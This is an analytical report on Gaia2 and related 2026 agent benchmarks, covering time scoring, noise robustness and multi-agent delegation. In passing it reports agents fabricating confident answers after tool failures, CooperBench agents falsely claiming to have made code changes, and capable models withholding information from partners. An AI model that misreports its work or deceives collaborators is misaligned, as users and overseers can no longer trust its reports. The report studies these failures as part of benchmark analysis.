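Training can improve timing without a faster server. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on the games Frogger and Snake. It also counted time in tokens, so a game that moves every 50 tokens puts the model under more pressure than one that moves every 200. The table shows scores on Snake for four versions of the training, each adding one change to the version above it.

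| Training | Familiar tasks, 200 tokens | Familiar tasks, 50 tokens | New task, 200 tokens | New task, 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Game keeps moving | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Model sees changes while it reasons | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Time pressure rises gradually | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

The largest gain under heavy time pressure came from training in a game that didn't wait for the model to act. The final version also beat a model trained to act without any reasoning, so it had learned something about when thinking was worth the delay, not just to stop thinking. The evidence comes from one small model and two simple games, but it shows that timing can be a skill separate from hardware speed.

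The third row of the table also suggests a possible improvement to Gaia2. Showing notifications during reasoning, as well as before each step, might help slow models notice that their plans are out of date.

*ARE* predicted in 2025 that good results on time scenarios would take "some modeling effort beyond scaling training". Schneider and colleagues' results partly support this prediction. Training under a running clock helped, while more of the usual training, in which the environment pauses while the model works, may not help much.

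*Timely Machine* (2026) tests time management another way. In its text games, it first measures a model's average time per step, then sets the time limit as a multiple of that average. A model that takes 40 seconds per step gets ten times as long as one that takes 4 seconds. Both can take about the same number of steps, so the result depends less on speed and more on how well each model uses its time.

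### Newer scores on the time split

Newer models have scored much higher than those of 2025. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (October 2026) reports scores on 32 time scenarios of 21.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 25.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and 28.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, all in a simple loop like Meta's. The paper's own multi-agent system scored 37.5% with Gemini 3 Flash.

The meaning of these scores depends on whether generation time counted. If it did, the best single agent's 28.1% is more than triple the 8.5% that led the 2025 leaderboard, which would fit the move to lighter, faster "Flash" models. If it didn't, the fair comparison is with the 2025 instant-mode scores, where GPT-5 did better, at 34.4%. The sample is also so small that the difference between 25.0% and 37.5% is four scenarios, and one scenario separates each of the three single agents from the next.

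### Should speed count?

There is a strong case for counting the model's speed. One of Gaia2's sample requests asks the agent to wait a minute for party guests to reply, then immediately report how many glasses to buy, because the user is standing in line at the shop. An answer that arrives after the user has paid is useless, however well reasoned. Leaving out the delay can also lead a developer to choose the wrong model, as Pan and colleagues' scores from paused play would have done for a live game. *System1-Arena* (2026) cites earlier work in which matching model size to the time limit improved results in a trading simulation and a fighting game.

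A score that includes speed depends partly on how the provider served the model on the day of the test. New chips could raise it and heavy traffic could lower it without any change to the model. A developer who sees only GPT-5's 0.0% can't tell whether to buy faster computing, lower the effort setting or train the model to plan better. GPT-5 scored 34.4% in instant mode, which is a reason to try the first two before concluding that the model can't follow timed instructions.

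Gaia2 should therefore report scores in both modes, along with the provider and the typical time per step. The default score is more useful to someone who wants to use the agent now, and the instant score is more useful for comparing models over time. Researchers could also test speeds in between by adding only part of each response time to the simulated clock. Adding half, for example, would let them estimate how the same agent would do on hardware twice as fast.

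## How much of the noise score is robustness to noise?

Robustness to noise probably accounts for rather little of the noise score. A noise scenario is an ordinary Gaia2 scenario with disturbances added, so an agent that can't do the ordinary version will usually fail the noisy one too. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 27.7% on the noise split, but it had failed more than two thirds of the same scenarios without the disturbances. Only the drop from its undisturbed score is evidence about robustness, and that drop was 3.5 points in one measurement and 7.4 in another.

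### What Gaia2 injects

The noise split makes tool calls fail at random in the 160 Gaia2-mini scenarios and changes the tools' descriptions and signatures (the form a call must take). It also adds irrelevant events while the agent works, such as spam emails or new products in the shop. The defaults in *ARE* are a failure probability of 0.1 and 10 random events per minute.

If an agent makes 20 tool calls, two will fail on average, and there is an 88% chance that at least one will. These failures should be easy to overcome, because a retry has a 90% chance of working. The random events are irrelevant to the task, unlike the distractors in adaptability scenarios, but notifications of new emails still take up space in the agent's context.

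These settings don't give every model the same amount of noise. An agent that makes 50 calls meets about five failures, so agents that search more thoroughly meet more failures. Slow models also get more random events, because the clock keeps running. A model that takes 40 seconds per step gets six or seven between steps, while a model that takes 4 seconds usually gets none. Two models that are equally good at ignoring spam could therefore get different noise scores.

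### One model at four noise levels

Froger and colleagues ran Claude 4 Sonnet on Gaia2-mini at four levels of noise, varying the failure probability and the rate of random events. Medium is the default level.

| Noise level | None | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (%) | 31.2 | 35.0 | 23.8 | 8.1 |

Enough noise clearly hurts performance, since the model lost about three quarters of its successes at the high level. The effect of the default setting is much less certain. The four scores correspond to 50, 56, 38 and 13 scenarios out of 160, which suggests a single run at each level. Low noise surely didn't help the model, so the rise from 50 to 56 is probably chance, and chance could also explain much of the fall from 50 to 38.

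The main results table has a second measurement at the default setting, 27.7, averaged over three runs. Subtracting it from 31.2 gives a loss of 3.5 points, while subtracting the 23.8 from the noise-level experiment gives 7.4, about twice as much for the same model and scenarios.

### Noise scores follow core scores

Froger and colleagues published a no-noise score on Gaia2-mini only for Claude 4 Sonnet. For other models, the nearest substitute is the plain average of the model's five core scores. Dividing a model's noise score by that average gives a rough idea of how much of its performance it keeps under noise.

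| Model | Core average | Noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 48.2 | 35.4 | 0.73 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking | 40.1 | 31.2 | 0.78 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 37.6 | 27.7 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.0 | 20.4 | 0.73 |
| Kimi-K2 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 18.1 | 6.9 | 0.38 |
| GPT-OSS 120B (high) | 14.1 | 14.6 | 1.04 |

GPT-5 (high), Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro have almost the same ratio, although their noise scores range from 20.4 to 35.4. GPT-5 therefore seems to lead on the noise split because it is better at the tasks, and there is no sign here that it copes with noise better than Gemini does. Across all 14 entries in the paper's main results, the correlation between core average and noise score is about 0.96, so the core scores alone would have predicted most of the noise ranking.

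The ratios are less reliable. GPT-OSS 120B's ratio of 1.04 would mean that noise helped it. When both scores are small, a different result on a few scenarios can change the ratio a lot, so Kimi-K2's 0.91 is weak evidence that it is more robust than GPT-5. Qwen3-235B Thinking's 0.38 is low enough to be worth investigating, but its noise score is only 6.9, with a standard error of 2 points.

The denominator is also a problem, because Gaia2-mini may differ in difficulty from the full set. Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 37.6 on the full core splits but scored only 31.2 on Gaia2-mini without noise. If that difference is real, the smaller set is harder, and most of the 9.9-point gap between Claude's core average and its noise score is not due to noise. Dividing the noise score of 27.7 by 31.2 gives 0.89, so the default noise would reduce Claude's successes by about a ninth instead of a quarter.

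### Comparing the same scenarios with and without noise

A paired comparison removes this problem. The researcher runs each scenario several times in both conditions. If *c*ᵢ is the share of undisturbed runs of scenario *i* that pass and *p*ᵢ is the share of noisy runs that pass, then over *n* scenarios

$$C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_i,\qquad P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i,\qquad \text{relative loss}=\frac{C-P}{C}.$$

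Scenario difficulty affects both scores, so it can no longer be mistaken for an effect of noise. Reports should give the absolute loss, *C* − *P*, alongside the relative loss, because the score of a model that solves almost no scenarios can fall only slightly.

Each scenario needs more than one run per condition. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models on 24 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard and found that two undisturbed runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Comparing one clean run with one noisy run and attributing every difference to the noise would therefore have shown a large effect even if the noise did nothing.

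Half of the data needed for Gaia2 may already exist. Meta has run its 2025 models on every core scenario, so the results for the 160 in Gaia2-mini would give an undisturbed score for each model without any new runs.

### Equal clean scores, unequal losses

Several 2026 benchmarks compare scores with and without noise. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, to tasks from VitaBench, another interactive benchmark, and to search questions. The team ran 24 model configurations four times on each task. A language model wrote the noise, using a prompt the team had tuned to harm performance as much as possible while keeping each task solvable. Scores fell by 20.8% on average.

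Paired results can distinguish models that score about the same without noise. On the τ²-bench tasks, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.70 and Claude 4 Sonnet with thinking scored 0.69. When the tools were noisy, o3 fell to 0.57 and Claude to 0.46. If a leaderboard listed only the noisy scores, readers couldn't tell whether o3 was more robust or just better at customer service.

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) found larger differences among newer models. The researchers took 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks and made 12 altered versions of each task. Each version removes information, adds irrelevant information or adds false information in one of four places: the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier context or the tool descriptions. The average relative loss was 21.8% on APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law, and 26.4% on Toolathlon, which covers work across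 ordinary software.

| Model | APEX-Agents, clean | APEX-Agents, altered | Relative loss | Relative loss on Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 5.7% | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 15.8% | 11.6% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 15.5% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 43.1% | 40.8% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 2.5% | 28.1% |

Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max had the same clean score on APEX-Agents, but Qwen lost almost three times as much under noise. Kimi-K3 was the most robust of the ten models on APEX-Agents but only average on Toolathlon. More capable models tended to lose less, but the link was too weak to be statistically significant. The figures for single models are rough because each task ran once per version. Qwen's clean score on Toolathlon was 12%, or three tasks out of 25.

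These results make it less likely that the matching ratios of three models on Gaia2 reflect a general rule. Robustness varies between models and between kinds of disturbance, and Gaia2's default noise may be too mild to show the differences.

Xu and colleagues also found that when Hunyuan-3-High succeeded on altered tasks, it used 73% more tokens on average than on clean ones. The median barely changed, so a few very long runs caused the increase. Success rates don't measure this difference. A Gaia2 agent that took 100 steps to get around a failing tool would score the same as one that simply tried again.

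### Errors that a retry can fix

*ReliabilityBench* (Aayush Gupta, 2026) separates faults that retrying can fix, such as a timeout or a temporary rate limit, from those it can't, such as a suspended account. In tests with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a simple agent loop recovered from 38 of 47 faults. An agent that also wrote reflections on its failures recovered from 35 of 52, so the extra deliberation didn't help.

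Newer models may have little trouble with this kind of fault. *AgentFaultBench* (Sachin Gupta, 2026) injected tool errors into an isolated installation of GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. Advice on recovery helped GPT-4o mini, but the newer Sol and Claude models completed the recoverable cases without it. The tasks were narrow, since the prompt supplied the text the agent had to write, but Gaia2's random failures are recoverable in the same way.

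Software can handle many of these failures too. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) lists agent frameworks with built-in retries, including a Google plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times. If each call fails independently 10% of the time, the first call and all three retries fail together once in 10,000 times. A harness with such a plugin could remove most of the tool failures from Gaia2's noise split without any change to the model.

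Other faults call for a different response. *Bench2Robust* (2026) distinguishes cases where the agent should retry, cases where it should switch to another tool, and cases where it has no way left to complete the task and should stop and hand the problem over. An agent that always retries would do well on the first kind and badly on the other two, but an average over all three would hide this.

### Wrong answers that look right

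A tool can also return something false without an error message. Kraishan compared three visible faults with an invisible one, in which the tool returned a plausible but wrong value.

| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same final state as a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Tool no longer available | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Parameter renamed | 91.2% | 59.2% |
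| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents noticed the three visible faults equally often, although these need quite different responses. They were much worse at noticing wrong values. An instruction to check every result made no difference in the two models Kraishan tested it on. Reasoning models noticed fewer faults than ordinary models from the same family but changed their plans more often, and both kinds recovered about equally well.

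The right-hand column records only the state of the apps, so wrong values may do more harm than the little it shows. For example, an agent that reads a false balance and reports it to the user still leaves the apps in the correct state. Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery, because the agent couldn't get the tool back by retrying.

This also helps explain why benchmarks disagree about which noise is worst. Wang and colleagues found that outright execution failures did more damage than incomplete or redundant tool results, but their failures include unavailable tools and services, some of which may resemble Kraishan's missing tool more than a passing timeout. In *ToolRobustBench* (2026), seven models succeeded on 93% to 100% of undisturbed tasks but on only 45.5% when the tools' output was disturbed, the worst result of any category. A fault can be hard to handle because the agent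 can't easily detect it or because it can't easily repair it.

False tool descriptions cause similar trouble. Xu and colleagues found that rewriting a tool's description lowered Hunyuan-3-High's score by 21.1 points, compared with 5.3 for removing a tool and 4.3 for adding a fake one. Each figure rests on about 20 tasks, but the larger drop is plausible because a call to a missing tool produces an error, while a tool with a false description still runs. The team also read 30 failed runs by another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and in 27 of them the model never remarked that anything might be wrong.

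Gaia2's default noise consists mainly of disturbances the agent can see, and none of them makes an app return a false value. A high noise score is therefore weak evidence that an agent would catch a wrong phone number or an outdated price. A task that included such an error, such as the wrong city for a friend in the Contacts app, would be fair only if the right city appeared somewhere else on the phone.

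A pass-or-fail score also leaves out how an agent fails. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of runs with faults, and ended 6% to 26% of them with a confident, invented answer. Agents invented answers most often, in up to 38% of runs, when the tool returned only part of the data. When the tool refused the request outright, they more often admitted that they couldn't finish. On Gaia2, an agent that tells the user it couldn't open Contacts and an agent that makes up a city both score zero, though the user would much prefer the first.

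## What does the agent-to-agent split show about collaboration?

The agent-to-agent split tests whether a model can get work done by giving instructions to copies of itself. That is only one kind of collaboration, and a low score can't show whether the fault lay in the instructions or in how they were carried out. Running the two roles on different models can partly separate these causes. Other studies from 2025 and 2026 agree that adding agents often lowers scores and helps most when a task divides into independent parts, but their findings differ on whether stronger models make better partners.

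### Asking an app in words

In this split, an app-agent replaces each app on the phone. The main agent, which receives the user's request, can't call the apps' tools or see what they return, so it has to message the app-agent in ordinary language. The app-agent works only when the main agent messages it. It makes the tool calls in its own loop and sends back a report. By default, the main agent and all the app-agents run on the same model in the same harness.

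Froger and colleagues modelled the split on real software, where some companies now offer an agent in place of tools that other programs could call directly. Google's protocol for connecting such agents, announced in April 2025, is also called Agent2Agent.

For the search question about which city most of the user's friends live in, the exchange might go like this:

1. The main agent asks the Chats app-agent who has a one-to-one conversation with the user.
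2. The Chats app-agent lists the conversations, leaves out the groups and reports 12 names.
3. The main agent sends the names to the Contacts app-agent and asks for each person's city.
4. The Contacts app-agent looks up the 12 entries and reports the cities.
5. The main agent counts the cities and tells the user the answer.

Either agent can make this task fail. Only the main agent has read the user's definition of a friend, so if it just asks for "the user's friends", the Chats app-agent has to guess what that means. If the main agent words the request well but the app-agent stops after the first eight names, the main agent has no list to check them against. Either mistake may give the user the wrong city, and the score would be the same.

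The agent-to-agent split tests delegation under one lead. *ARE* treats the app-agents as part of the environment and contrasts them with "symmetric peers". The app-agents have no aims of their own, so the shopping app-agent doesn't push more expensive shoes and the calendar app-agent doesn't bargain for a time that suits another guest. No two agents share responsibility for the same piece of work. The default setting also leaves out unfamiliar partners, since the model delegates to a copy of itself, which has the same habits.

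### GPT-5 loses the most

The table compares each model's agent-to-agent score with its average over the five core splits.

| Model | Core average | Agent-to-agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 48.2 | 17.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 37.6 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.0 | 20.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 20.7 | 18.3 |
| GPT-4o | 8.4 | 5.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.3 | 9.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.5 | 4.6 |

GPT-5 (high) is the one clear exception to a strong correlation between core average and agent-to-agent score. It has the best core average but scores below Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi-K2 when it has to delegate. Across the 14 entries in the paper's main results, the correlation is about 0.85, and it rises to about 0.97 without GPT-5 (high). For the other models, the split therefore adds little information beyond the core scores.

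GPT-5 scored twice as much on the noise versions of the same scenarios, so the choice of scenarios can't explain its fall. Slowness is a plausible cause. Each request now sets off a second loop of reasoning inside the app-agent, and if that reasoning also advances the simulated clock, a slow model loses time twice. GPT-5's higher score at low effort, 24.6, fits this explanation. But at high effort GPT-5 might also write poor instructions or fail to use the reports it gets back. Running the split in instant mode would help tell these causes apart.

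Claude's loss from delegation is probably much smaller than it appears in the table. Claude scored 31.2 on Gaia2-mini with ordinary tools and no noise, and 3.3 points lower with delegation on the same scenarios, a difference of about five scenarios out of 160. In a second experiment with the same delegation set-up, it scored 29.3, which would make the loss 1.9 points. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

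Froger and colleagues conclude that this kind of collaboration benefits weaker models more than frontier ones. The table supports this only for the two Llama models, and Llama 3.3 barely changes. GPT-4o is about as weak as Maverick on the core splits, but its score falls by more than a third on the agent-to-agent split. Maverick's gain of 1.9 points is uncertain because its agent-to-agent score has a standard error of 1.3 points and its core average comes from a different set of scenarios.

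### Replacing more of the apps

The evidence that delegation helps Maverick comes mainly from a separate experiment. Froger and colleagues varied the collaborator ratio, *r*, which is the share of apps that app-agents replace. The main agent has all the apps' tools at *r* = 0 and none of them at *r* = 1, the default.

As *r* increased, Maverick made fewer errors per tool call, and its chance of solving a scenario at least once rose faster with repeated attempts. Claude 4 Sonnet showed no such benefit. Its score for a given number of tokens levelled off in the same way with or without app-agents, and its tool error rate hardly changed.

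The comparison for Maverick counts attempts, while the one for Claude counts tokens. A team of agents will usually generate more text per attempt than a single agent, so Maverick's team may have solved more scenarios partly because it did more work. Plotting both models against tokens would show whether delegation makes Maverick more efficient or just lets it use more tokens.

There is still good reason to expect some real benefit for a weak model. An agent with direct access has to choose among 101 tools and keep every search result in its context. With the split, a Contacts app-agent sees only its own app's tools, and the main agent receives only a short report. A strong model that can handle all 101 tools has less to gain. Froger and colleagues add that developers may have trained current models mainly to plan and use tools alone over long tasks, in which case passing messages adds work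 and new chances for error.

### Mixed teams

When the same model both delegates and executes tasks, the score can't separate good delegation from good execution, because changing the model changes both. Froger and colleagues therefore tested Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 4 Sonnet in all four pairings of delegator and executor. The table gives pass@1 in percent.

| | Maverick as main agent | Claude as main agent |
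|---|---|---|
| Maverick as app-agents | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Claude as app-agents | 18.3 | 29.3 |

The paper gives conflicting scores for the two mixed teams. Its table, which this report follows, gives 18.3 for Maverick leading Claude app-agents and 16.2 for Claude leading Maverick app-agents, but its text swaps them. *ARE* contains the same table and the same conflicting text, so it doesn't settle which is right.

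Some conclusions hold either way. A stronger model in either role roughly doubles the score of the all-Maverick team, and neither mixed team comes close to the all-Claude one. Both delegation and execution therefore matter. Which matters more depends on the disputed figures. If *S* with two letters is a team's score, with the main agent's initial first and the app-agents' second, the average effect of upgrading the main agent from Maverick (M) to Claude (C) is

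$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(S_{CM}-S_{MM})+(S_{CC}-S_{MC})\right].$$

With the table's figures, this comes to 9.35 points, and the same calculation for the app-agents gives 11.45. With the text's figures, the two results are swapped. A developer who can afford the expensive model in only one role would want to know which result is larger, but the difference is only about two points and comes from a single pair of models.

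The mixed teams also show that the loss from delegating depends heavily on which model does the delegated work. Claude scored 31.2 with direct access to the tools and 29.3 through Claude app-agents. Through Maverick app-agents it scored 16.2 or 18.3, a loss of 48% or 41%. When an assistant has to work with other companies' agents, its results will probably depend a lot on those agents, and the standard score doesn't measure this.

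Crossing the roles doesn't isolate communication, though. A better main agent may write clearer requests, but it may also be better at working out what the task needs, which it would have to do alone too. A test would come closer to measuring delegation if it gave every main agent the same app-agents and compared each result with the main agent's score when it has the tools itself. The platform already supports mixed teams, so this would need new runs but no new scenarios.

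### Work that divides and work that doesn't

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison of single agents and teams. It tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team design, using OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models on six benchmarks. The five designs were a single agent, agents that worked separately, agents that debated as equals, workers under a lead agent, and a lead agent whose workers could also talk to each other. All the designs had the same prompts, tools and total computing budget, so a team couldn't score higher just by generating more text.

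The led team is the design closest to Gaia2's. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Led team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial research) | 34.9 | 63.1 | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8 | 31.9 | +0.2% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9 | 62.1 | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 52.2 | 50.6 | −3.1% |
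| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4 | 27.8 | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8 | 28.2 | −50.3% |

The average change over all the team designs and benchmarks was −0.3%, but results varied enormously between tasks. Kim and colleagues read runs from the two extremes to find out why. On the finance tasks, one worker could study the news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and the lead combined their findings. In PlanCraft, a single agent could make a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the item. When a team did it, only one of the three agents did necessary work, while the other two researched the recipe and checked an inventory that everyone could already see.

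Gaia2's search question about friends' cities falls between these cases. The Contacts app-agent can look up 12 cities without any other information about the task, but it first needs the names from the Chats app-agent. On the phone, however, the work is split by app whether or not that suits the task. The score therefore measures how well a model works under an imposed division of labour, which is weak evidence of whether it can judge when to divide work.

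Kim and colleagues also found that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks, because there is less left to gain and coordination still adds overhead. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) put this idea in the title of the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. It would also fit Froger and colleagues' suggestion that weaker models benefit more.

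The exact threshold of 45% deserves caution. On Workbench, debate raised the average from 62.9% to 66.4%, even though single agents already scored well above the threshold. The led teams did worse on Terminal-Bench, where single agents scored well below it. The rule matched the result in 94% of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, but the statistical case for it is weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest. The threshold depends on how the single agent's score changes the effect of adding agents, and the estimate for that didn't clearly pass their strictest test. The estimate that passed was for the single agent's score by itself, which mainly shows that teams also do well where single agents do well.

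Kim and colleagues also tested mixed teams on BrowseComp-Plus. In all three model families, teams with strong workers and a weaker lead beat teams with a strong lead and weaker workers. This is a modest reason to trust the Gaia2 paper's table over its text, since the table also shows a larger effect for the app-agents. More surprisingly, a better model in one role doesn't always improve the team. Among Anthropic's models, a weak lead with strong workers scored 42%, while a team of all strong models scored 32%.

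### Two programmers, one codebase

Agents have a harder time when nobody is in charge. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents different features to add to the same software project. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other but not see each other's code. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features. The benchmark has 652 such tasks, and in most of them the natural solutions conflict.

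Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks. A single agent that had to add both features succeeded about twice as often. On a smaller set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

The fall in success with team size may overstate how much coordination worsens. If each extra agent brings its own feature, more features have to work for the task to count as a success. If each feature worked independently 82.8% of the time, two would both work 68.6% of the time, three would all work 57% of the time, and four 47%. The observed rates for teams of three and four are still well below these figures, so coordination probably did get worse as teams grew.

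Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps sending messages, which reduced conflicts between their edits but didn't raise the success rate. Agents that sent a plan in their first turn had conflicts in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for those that didn't. But changes can merge cleanly and still not work together. In one case, the agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use.

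Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs closely. In 42% of them, an agent had received its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code wouldn't exist. In 32%, an agent broke a promise. One agent, for example, said it would add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the merged code. The remaining 26% were failures to communicate, such as leaving a direct question unanswered.

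The broken promises have a close parallel in Gaia2, where the main agent also depends on reports about work it can't see. If the Calendar app-agent reports that it has moved an event when it hasn't, the main agent may pass the false report on to the user. The other problems are less likely there, because the app-agents never work on competing plans. A good agent-to-agent score is therefore weak evidence that two copies of the model could share a codebase.

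By September 2026, better organisation had closed the gap on part of the benchmark. In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents respond to problems in their shared work by proposing rules, such as requiring a review before anyone merges a change to a shared interface, and software enforced the rules the team adopted. On 47 CooperBench tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, one agent working alone solved 26, an ordinary pair solved 13, and a pair with enforced rules solved 28. The ordinary pair again did half as well as the single agent, even with a newer model. The difference between 26 and 28 is too small to show that a pair with rules beats one agent, but the rules seem to have removed most of the penalty for working together. Du and colleagues also excluded 183 of the 652 tasks as broken, so the original success rates were probably too low for both single agents and pairs.

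Teams scored higher on longer projects. Across ten software projects and three models, a single agent completed 8.2% of the groups of requirements, an eight-member team without enforced rules completed 14.1%, and the same kind of team with enforced rules completed 19.8%. The team with enforced rules used about twice as many tokens as the single agent, and slightly more tokens per problem fixed. As with Maverick, part of the gain may come from using more tokens.

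### When the lead can change the plan

*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* tests teams of agents on Gaia2, but not on the agent-to-agent split. It compares a single agent in a simple loop with several team designs on 32 scenarios from each of four core splits: execution, search, adaptability and time. A lead agent, or orchestrator, creates each worker for a particular part of the task and chooses its goal, background information, tools and number of steps. A Gaia2 main agent instead gets one worker per app and can't change the workers' tools.

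The table shows the average success rate in percent for the single agent and three of the team designs. The column headings name the model that does the work.

| Design | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 33.6 | 46.9 | 44.5 |
| AutoAgents (team fixed in advance) | 20.3 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| AOrchestra (lead can react when a worker finishes) | 39.8 | 39.8 | 43.0 |
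| POrchestra (worker can ask for changes partway) | 47.7 | 53.9 | 55.5 |

Teams planned in advance did much worse than a single agent. AutoAgents failed every adaptability scenario with all three models, as one might expect when a friend's reply changes the task after the plan is fixed. In POrchestra, the paper's own design, a worker that lacks a tool or finds its goal out of date can pause, ask the lead for a change, and then continue with its earlier work still in context. POrchestra beat the single agent with every model.

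The Gemini column is the fairest comparison, because Gemini 3 Flash led every orchestrated team, whichever model was the worker. The gain there is seven points, or nine scenarios out of 128. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the worker, POrchestra scored 47.7, 14.1 points above DeepSeek alone but less than one point above Gemini alone. Much of that gain could come from adding a stronger model rather than from teamwork. The result with DeepSeek-V4-Flash is harder to explain this way, since the team's 55.5 is well above what either model scored alone. That team also cost 36% less per task than the single DeepSeek agent, partly because each worker had fewer tools and less text to read.

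Another experiment in the paper comes closer to measuring delegation as a skill. It trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, only as the lead, using workers' requests for changes as evidence of what was wrong with the lead's earlier instructions. This raised POrchestra's average on the same four splits from 29.7 to 49.2, which suggests that a model can learn to delegate better without any improvement in the workers. Such learning would be hard to detect from a same-model score on the agent-to-agent split.

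These results agree with Kim and colleagues' finding that a poor division of labour can be worse than none. The 2025 finding was that app-agents brought Claude 4 Sonnet no benefit per token, but these results show that this isn't a general limit on teams in Gaia2's environment. A lead that can choose its workers and change their instructions may do better than one that must work through a fixed set of apps.

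### Are stronger models better partners?

Other strong models besides GPT-5 (high) have also done badly when working with other agents. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested eight models that were told to maximise their group's revenue and could help each other without losing anything themselves. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. The researchers automated one side of the communication to see whether a model failed because it couldn't do the task or because it didn't help. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. Clear protocols roughly doubled the performance of models that couldn't do the task well, and small rewards for sharing helped those that withheld information.

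The same method would suit Gaia2. Replacing the app-agents with a program that always answers a clear request correctly would show how much of GPT-5's fall comes from the instructions it gives. This would be a cleaner test than using Claude for the app-agents, because Claude also makes mistakes.

Models that do well alone can also struggle with partners from elsewhere. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had to cooperate without a fixed protocol and found that good solo performers often did worse in pairs. Letting the stronger agent start often helped, which again suggests that the opening instructions matter.

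The newest evidence is more favourable to strong models. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), coding agents set the best scores for cooperating with unfamiliar partners in two games, Overcooked V2 and Yokai. In Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own, they did worse than specialised methods when playing with copies of themselves, but much better when paired with a separately built bot. Only the most capable models reached the top scores. Weaker ones did worse with copies of themselves and with other partners.

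The Hanabi players that were best with their own copies weren't the best with a stranger, which is a reason for caution about Gaia2's default setting. A second score with app-agents from several developers would show whether the same is true of assistants on a phone.

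## How much of a split score comes from the software around the model?

The choice of harness usually moves a model's score by only a few points if the harness works properly with the model, but a harness that doesn't can determine nearly the whole score. Kimi 2.6 scored near zero on Gaia2 in one harness and 94.3% on search in another. A split score therefore reflects the model, harness and provider together, and a fault in the harness or at the provider can look like a missing ability in the model.

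### Kimi's lost tool calls

Caciolai and colleagues ran six of their seven 2026 models in OpenClaw, but the seventh, Kimi 2.6, scored near zero there. They traced the problem to how OpenClaw read Kimi's output. Kimi streams its reasoning and tool calls in separate fields, and OpenClaw dropped both, so even correct calls would have changed nothing on the phone. In OpenCode, Kimi averaged 66.5 over the four splits, third among the seven models.

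A score near zero on every split, including the easy ones, is a good reason to check the connection before blaming the model. A fault that loses only some of the calls would be much harder to notice. Suppose a harness loses 2% of tool calls and each loss ruins the run. About 82% of runs with ten calls would avoid a loss, but only 36% of runs with 50 calls would. The model would then score well on short tasks and poorly on long ones, which would look like a weakness at long tasks.

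Two other limits in the same experiment could have been mistaken for weaknesses of the models. The open models ran with a context window of 131,000 tokens, which cut off up to 34% of runs in Japanese and 44% in Hindi. Caciolai and colleagues repeated the runs that failed only for this reason with a larger window and scored them again. They also left out Qwen 3.5 models with fewer than 9 billion parameters, because the harness couldn't reliably get them to make tool calls.

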